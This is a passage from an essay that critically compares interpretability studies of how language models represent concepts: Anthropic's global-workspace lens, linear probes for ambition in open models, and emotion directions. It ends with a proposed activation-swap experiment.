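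The lens's clear rule for counting vectors is a poor rule for counting concepts. "Bank" has one vector for two concepts, and "prompt injection" has no vector of its own because it is more than one token. Several vectors can also express a single idea. After reading only the word "shark", the model had active vectors for "whale", "fish" and "ocean".

Gurnee and colleagues also found possible signs that the model detects errors. They told it not to think about something while it copied out a sentence. It nearly always failed, in that the vector for the forbidden thing became active. A vector for a word beginning with "fail" was also active in 93 per cent of trials, and the one for "damn" in 82 per cent. Before the training that turned the model into an assistant, the figures were 17 and 30 per cent. This doesn't show that the model noticed its failures, because it almost never succeeded and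 there was little to compare them with. The instruction alone might have activated these vectors, as the researchers acknowledge. To meet Allen's criteria, the model would have to register failure more often when it fails than when it succeeds, and then improve.

The paper's largest claim is that Claude has something like a global workspace. In the neuroscientific theory of that name, the brain runs many specialised processes separately, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared store that all of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues claim only that Claude has some of the functions of such a store, and they take no position on whether it has experiences. Their claim about concepts is more modest and better supported. The capacity is answering two-step questions. A model could do this by memorising which numbers go with which descriptions, but in the cases where the swap worked,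 the model was doing more than that.

Anthropic's public summary makes a stronger claim than the paper does. It says Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" when researchers prevented it from using these representations. In the paper, the strongest version of this intervention reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero. But the model did much better on mathematics problems when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly.

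The outside evidence is mostly commentary and related work. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces responses that the company invited, including one from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of the workspace in the brain. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain that they discussed the Anthropic report with one of the company's researchers while it was still changing, partly in response to their questions, so they acted more like reviewers than like people repeating the experiments. The blog post *J-Space* applies the lens to a small example on an open model, which tests the method but not the results for Claude. Earlier work by Li and colleagues provides more relevant support. Using a simpler lens, they found the unspoken middle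 step of two-step questions in a model's activations and changed the model's answer by altering that step.

### Ambition in seven open models

In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues specified what counts as an instance of a concept more carefully than either Anthropic team did. They defined ambition, investigation, democracy and envy, then had GPT-4o write pairs of short texts for each. The two texts in a pair had the same sentence structure, but only one expressed the concept. In one pair for ambition, a confident Jake announces, "I aim to reach a million followers this year," and Sarah posts with certainty, "I need the followers to see this." GPT-4o also checked the labels, using a prompt that the researchers refined until its judgements matched people's more than 90 per cent of the time. This produced between 8,296 and 15,350 examples for each concept.

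The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, two Gemma 2 models and four Qwen2.5 models. For each concept and layer, they trained a linear probe to separate texts that expressed the concept from texts that did not. For ambition in Llama-3-8B, probes on the last token's activation were right 81 per cent of the time at the first layer and 92 per cent at the last. Results were similar for the other concepts and models.

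The researchers used two controls to rule out that the probe had learned the concept by itself. Accuracy fell to about 50 per cent when they shuffled the labels or scrambled the input. When they reduced the probe from 4,096 adjustable numbers to 80, it was still right 80 to 88 per cent of the time at the three layers they report. These controls show that the probe depends on information in the activations, but not that the information is about ambition, because a probe that relied on words such as "aim" and "million" would pass both.

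Another of their results makes this a serious possibility. They averaged the vectors that the model assigns to tokens before any layer processes them. This average is roughly a list of the words in the text without their order. A probe on it was right 87 per cent of the time. Most of what distinguishes the two sets of texts can therefore be found in their vocabulary alone.

Abdelwahab and colleagues reply with a test on longer texts. For each concept, they had GPT-4o write 50 stories of 32 sentences, only two of which expressed the concept. On average, the probe's output on the latest word rose above 0.5 during those two sentences and fell again afterwards. A probe on the average of all the words so far showed no such pattern, so they concluded that the models do more than register which words occur. But averaging over a whole story is bound to dilute two sentences. A fairer comparison would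 average only the last twenty words or so, and given the 87 per cent on short texts, that average might well show the same pattern.

Errors in the labels also make the results less certain. If the labels are right 90 per cent of the time and the probe agrees with them 92 per cent of the time, the probe's true accuracy could be anywhere from 82 to 98 per cent, depending on how often the probe is right when the two disagree.

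The researchers did not intervene on the activations, so the study doesn't test causal use. It also doesn't test recombination, examine the models' own errors, or check whether the models connect ambition with anything else they have learned. Yet the paper opens with the claim that language models appear to be "concept machines" that infer concepts, which then drive what they write. Its experiments show that some information correlated with each concept is present in the activations. The researchers are more careful in their discussion of the results, saying only that such probes could help explore whether inferred concepts causally influence what a model writes.

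This is the easiest of the three studies for outsiders to check, because the models are open and the researchers released their datasets. Earlier probing studies of properties such as truth and verb tense make it plausible that the probes would work on other models, but they leave the question about vocabulary open.

### The verdicts side by side

| Criterion | Emotion concepts (April) | Ambition and others (May) | Global workspace (July) |
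|---|---|---|---|
| Individuation stated | Partly. One direction per word, with no rule for near-synonyms | Yes. A definition and labelled examples | Yes for vectors, no for concepts. One vector per token |
| Single structure | Partly. One direction for the present speaker, another for the other party | Not shown. Vocabulary may explain the results | Partly. Shared by many questions about a thing, but not by automatic tasks |
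| Causal use | Met. Steering changes choices and conduct | Untested | Met. Swaps give specific new answers |
| Recombination | Partly. The right emotion returns with the right person, but nobody swapped them | Untested | Partly. One vector serves several questions, but the lens can't show roles |
| Error | Untested | Untested | Suggestive at most |
| Links to other knowledge | Partly. The directions affect preferences and conduct | Untested | Met for countries, weaker for numbers |

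The row for error is the emptiest, perhaps because of how interpretability researchers treat a mismatch between a label and an activation. Sofroniew and colleagues removed responses unrelated to emotion as noise. Abdelwahab and colleagues counted disagreements with the label as errors by the probe. Gurnee and colleagues found some active tokens they couldn't interpret, and don't know whether these are noise or content they failed to recognise. This is all reasonable for building a good measuring instrument. But if a direction for envy became active on a passage about admiration, the researchers would need a way to tell whether they had mislabelled the direction or the model had mistaken admiration for envy.

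A study can be good even if many of its entries are marked "untested". Abdelwahab and colleagues wanted a way to monitor models with few resources, and a probe that relies on vocabulary may be good enough for that. The untested criteria matter only when someone uses the probe's accuracy to support a claim about what the model thinks.

### One sentence rewritten twice

Abdelwahab and colleagues write that their probe results are "evidence that the LLM infers these concepts". As a statement about ambition in Llama-3-8B, this could mean either of two things. The first uses "concept" as a cover term:

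*Llama-3-8B has the concept of ambition, in the sense that it contains whatever allows a probe to separate texts that express ambition from similar texts that don't.*

The experiment has already established this, and no later discovery about vocabulary could refute it. The second is a substantive attribution:

*Llama-3-8B represents a person's ambition in one way, whether a text states it or only implies it, and uses this representation to work out what the person will do and how they will feel.*

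To test the second statement, researchers could write passages about two colleagues, one ambitious and one content. Nina takes evening classes in finance and keeps asking when the director will retire, while Omar has turned down two promotions because he likes his present job. The researchers would keep only passages where the averaged word vectors don't reveal which person is ambitious. They would then take the direction that the probe uses and exchange Nina's and Omar's values along it at the last place where the passage names each of them. After that, the model would answer four questions:

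- Who is more ambitious?
- Who will apply for the director's job?
- Who would be more upset to be passed over?
- Who is more likely to move abroad for a promotion?

If the substantive attribution is true, all four answers should switch from Nina to Omar, while answers about unrelated facts, such as who is older, should stay the same. Exchanges of the same size along random directions, or along a direction for confidence, should not have this effect. If the model instead had a separate mechanism for each question, each with an even chance of depending on the probe's direction, all four answers would switch only one time in 16. If only the first answer switched, the direction would probably represent the word "ambitious" rather than anything the model uses to predict what people do.

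If no answers switched, the result would be hard to interpret by itself, because the model might store the information at other positions. The researchers should therefore first exchange the *entire* activations at the two names. If this switches all four answers, and exchanging only the values along the probe's direction switches none, then the probe reads something that the model doesn't use to answer these questions.
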